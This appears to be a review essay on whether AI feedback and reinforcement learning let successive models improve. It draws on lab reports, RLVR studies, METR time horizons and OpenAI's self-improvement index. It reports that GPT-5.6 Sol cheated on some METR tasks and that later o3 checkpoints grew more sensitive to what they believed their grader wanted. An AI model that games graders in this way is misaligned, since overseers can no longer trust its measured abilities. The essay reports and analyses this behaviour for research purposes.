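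*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on real mathematics. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through a training set, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

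The trained model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but the total doesn't show these gains because it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This works only if wrong answers carry their own penalty, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise finds that most of its method's benefit comes from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

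In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds, each aimed at the limit of what the model could currently solve. In each round, the model first attempted every problem 256 times to identify those it rarely or never solved. A teacher model then wrote solutions to about 20 of them. The model trained on those solutions, then on a suitable range of problems with GRPO. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. However, the teacher is an outside source of knowledge, and Yue and colleagues had already shown that a teacher's reasoning can extend what a model solves. The result therefore shows that successive generations can keep improving with a small amount of outside help, but doesn't establish that they can do so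 without it.

By 2026 the two sides disagreed more about how to describe the findings than about the findings themselves. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens ability where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. The two sides still disagree about scale. The clearest demonstrations of new ability use small models or artificial tasks, while the largest counts of gains and losses come from training recipes that did little to preserve rare solutions. A decisive test would follow many generations on fresh problems, without a teacher, and give the first model as many attempts as the whole chain had used.

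## What successive models from AI laboratories show

Companies that release large models have run similar loops at a much larger scale, usually combining feedback from people, older models and programs that check answers. Their later models are plainly better than their earlier ones, but so much else changes between releases that it is hard to tell how much AI feedback contributed.

### Human preferences in Llama 2 and Llama 3

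*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the chat version of the model in five rounds. Meta used more than a million human comparisons between pairs of answers to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The chat model generated several answers to each prompt and Meta trained it on the one with the highest reward, adding PPO in the last round. Annotators kept comparing answers from the latest chat models so that the reward models would stay accurate on those answers.

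When scored by the reward models, Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT more than half the time after the third round. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final model won more than 60% of comparisons. The result was much closer with human raters, who preferred the 70-billion-parameter model on 36% of about 4,000 prompts and ChatGPT on 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

The third round also made the model worse at writing rhyming verse. In that round, Meta trained only on answers from the previous round's model. In later rounds, it brought back the best answers from all earlier models.

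Touvron and colleagues think their model came to write better than its human annotators on some tasks because people can recognise a better answer than they could write. That would be a generation-verification gap with human graders, but it is their interpretation, not a measured result.

Llama 3 went through six rounds of training, each with new human preferences and new answers from the latest models. The published benchmark scores are for the finished models, so they don't show what each round added. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports that training the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on code written by the 405-billion-parameter model improved them significantly, but training the largest model on its own code didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Meta had no stronger model to teach the largest one, so it used an external check. It ran the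 code, returned the errors to the model, and kept the solutions that passed. About a fifth of the solutions were wrong at first but right after the model had seen the errors.

### Weak-to-strong training in Nemotron-4

NVIDIA called the loop behind Nemotron-4 340B "iterative weak-to-strong alignment." The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) explains that a much smaller model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, wrote the first training dialogues. NVIDIA trained an early checkpoint of its own model on them, and the result outperformed Mixtral. That model then wrote the dialogues for training a later checkpoint. More than 98% of the alignment data came from models, and people supplied about 20,000 examples.

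NVIDIA correctly concluded that the teacher did not limit how good the student could become, but the student's early checkpoint was already stronger than Mixtral's own pretrained model before it was trained on any of Mixtral's dialogues. The weak teacher's dialogues mostly trained a strong model to behave as an assistant, much as labels from a GPT-2-level model in OpenAI's experiments brought out abilities that GPT-4 already had. The next generation also started from a checkpoint with more pretraining, so the new teacher was not the only improvement.

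The final stage gives cleaner evidence because the pretrained model stayed the same. NVIDIA ran three rounds of preference training, using a reward model trained on 10,000 human-annotated examples. The score on MT-Bench, which an AI judge grades, rose from 7.90 to 8.22 out of 10. On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit, accuracy rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. The IFEval gain is better evidence because a model can't raise that score by matching a judge's preferences, although the benchmark measures instruction following, not reasoning.

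### A generator and verifier that train each other

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a loop in which a model and its grader improve together. It trains a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, so Lean can't check them as it checks AlphaProof's. Instead, a learned verifier lists each proof's faults and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1.

Human experts scored the first set of proofs, and DeepSeek trained the verifier to match their scores. A verifier can give a proof the right score while reporting faults that don't exist, so DeepSeek added a second check, called meta-verification, to test whether the reported faults were real. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by this check, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

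The generator has to write a proof and then grade it. Leaving out a condition on format, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0. The generator earns 0.24 if it gives the proof that score and describes the faults correctly, but nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. The reward therefore encourages the generator to find its own mistakes and fix them before it submits the proof.

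As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, so the verifier needs new labels. DeepSeek produced these by having the verifier read each proof many times and using meta-verification to confirm any fault it found. If a single reading catches an error 30% of the time, at least one of eight readings catches it 94% of the time. Training on the combined verdict teaches the next verifier to find in one reading the errors its predecessor needed several to find. The repeated readings play a role similar to search in AlphaGo Zero. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

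The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both results used many candidate proofs and many verifications per problem, so they reflect search as well as training. They also do not show how far the loop could go without people. Repeated verification helps only with errors that the verifier catches at least some of the time.

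### Older models as graders and teachers

Other developers have used a previous generation to train the next. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5 models to extract and clean text from documents and to write textbooks, questions and code for pretraining. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded some of Qwen3's answers during reinforcement learning, with a reference answer in its prompt. A grader that only has to compare an answer with a reference can mark problems it couldn't solve, so the model it trains can surpass it without much difficulty. Qwen3 also trained on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, which makes the older models' contribution hard to isolate.

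*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, describes a model that ranks its own answers to open-ended requests against written criteria. Moonshot continually retrained the model's judgement on tasks with checkable answers to keep it from drifting. The approach depends on better judgement on checkable tasks carrying over to open-ended ones.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, autonomously post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly underspecified prompt. If that run produced the released version of Luna, the trained model scored well below its trainer on most of OpenAI's published tests. Using a stronger model to train a weaker one saves human work, but it doesn't show that a model can train one better than itself.

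### Time horizons

Released models are improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

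The trend is more reliable than any single comparison between generations. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Increasing the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

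Cheating causes a larger problem, because a model that learns to exploit its graders can make it hard to measure how much better it is than its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it. R&D World reports that Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were left out. At 3.6 months per doubling, the difference between the first two figures equals over 16 months of progress. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

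### Holding pretraining nearly constant

One source of data comes close to separating reinforcement learning from pretraining. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve and argued that loss misses much of the progress. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the examples, with scores on a general capability index:

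| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher. Better pretraining, at least as measured by loss, therefore can't explain most of o3's lead, and later training probably does.

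That is strong evidence for reinforcement learning, but not for AI feedback. o1 and o3 also write long reasoning before they answer, so they use more computation per question than GPT-4o. Developers can add new tasks, human demonstrations and better checking programs at the same stage of training. The index doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the gain. A higher score also doesn't rule out less welcome changes, since later o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to what they believed their grader wanted.

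The pattern of gains suggests checkable rewards matter a great deal. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test whose setup has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, though limited early data make a change difficult to detect. Tasks that need judgement also lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. These results would fit with the gains coming mostly from external checkers, but laboratories have also put more effort and data into programming and mathematics.

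Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outside estimates have typically been too high. This makes it less likely that successors are better simply because they are bigger. But algorithmic progress covers any method that gets more ability from the same computation, including better data, architectures and reward design. Researchers also need compute to run the experiments that find those methods, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

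### OpenAI's self-improvement index

OpenAI has begun to measure how well its models help to develop other models. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes an internal set of tests based on real research tasks, such as debugging research systems, speeding up training code and improving another model. The company combines these tests into an "RSI Index", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
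|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50.0% | 50.8% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen | 29.3% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | 2.65% | 1.66% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8% | 29.6% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| RSI Index | 41.7% | 41.9% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

Sol beat GPT-5.5 on every test, so the improvement doesn't depend on how OpenAI combined the results. The index is harder to interpret. A simple average of the four tests would give Sol 47.3% and GPT-5.5 30.2%, and would put Luna below GPT-5.5, whereas the index puts Luna slightly above. As Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) points out, OpenAI has not published the full tasks, the weights or the formula, so 57.9% can't be read as a pass rate or as a measure of how close a model is to self-improvement.

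The index tests whether a model can do research work, so it also doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 helped train GPT-5.6 by supplying outputs or rewards. GPT-5.6 could have scored the same if it had learned only from people and checking programs.

### Disclosures that would separate the causes

A developer could isolate the effect of a better AI grader by training four models that differ only in their starting point and grader. Suppose they scored as follows:

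| | Older grader | Newer grader |
|---|---|---|
| Older pretrained model | 60 | 63 |
| Newer pretrained model | 70 | 74 |

A comparison of the two released models, in the top-left and bottom-right cells, shows a gain of 14 points, of which only 3 or 4 come from the grader. NVIDIA reported a partial comparison of this kind for Nemotron-4. It found that a stronger pretrained model helped when the data stayed the same, and that better data helped when the pretrained model stayed the same. To find out whether AI feedback was necessary, a developer would also need a run that used human preferences or an answer key instead, with the same prompts and amount of computation.

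Besides scores, a developer would have to state which grader supplied the reward for each skill and how well that grader could do the task itself. Results for every round, including the predecessor's results when given many attempts at each task, would show whether repeated training was still adding abilities or only making existing ones more reliable. The final evaluation should use people or checkers that played no part in training.

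Current proposals for transparency don't go this far. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. The compute figures could help separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, but none of the three measures would reveal who or what graded the answers.

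Outside reviewers can see more, although they can't always publish it. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to avoid helping competitors. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

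Even with this access, the causes are in dispute. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share falls below half once the calculation includes the extra compute Anthropic bought for experiments. Both estimates cover AI's help with research in general, and it would be even harder to estimate the share from AI-generated rewards.

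### What laboratories say about closing the loop

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently, which makes their public statements about it easy to misread. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some count any AI feedback on a model's development, while others mean a fully autonomous process. Anthropic already met the first definition in 2022, when it used AI preferences to help train its assistants. No laboratory has announced a fully autonomous process.

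Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes "closing the loop" as a future stage at which Claude could build and train its own successors, and states that "we are not there yet". Most of its evidence concerns coding and experiments, but one example deals directly with training signals. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of supervising a strong model with a weaker one. In a week, two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's ceiling. The agents recovered 97% after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computation.

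An AI system found a much better way to train a model on weak labels than people had found in the time they spent. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models at production scale. The agents could also test their ideas against a score based on correct answers, which a laboratory usually doesn't have when it needs a weak model to supervise a stronger one.

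Some of the essay's other figures depend on AI judges. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding sessions at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months, but another Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. The rise is too large to dismiss, and Anthropic also reports that its staff have to correct Claude less often. Still, a judge from the same model family may miss the same mistakes as the model it grades.

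OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places none of the three models at its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Huxiu distinguishes a system that keeps improving within fixed limits from one that also gets better at producing the next improvement, and finds insufficient public evidence of the second kind. A laboratory might have such evidence and keep it private. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of self-improvement research that outsiders can observe the most advanced work only through what laboratories choose to publish, and Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) describes an outside look at these efforts as rare.
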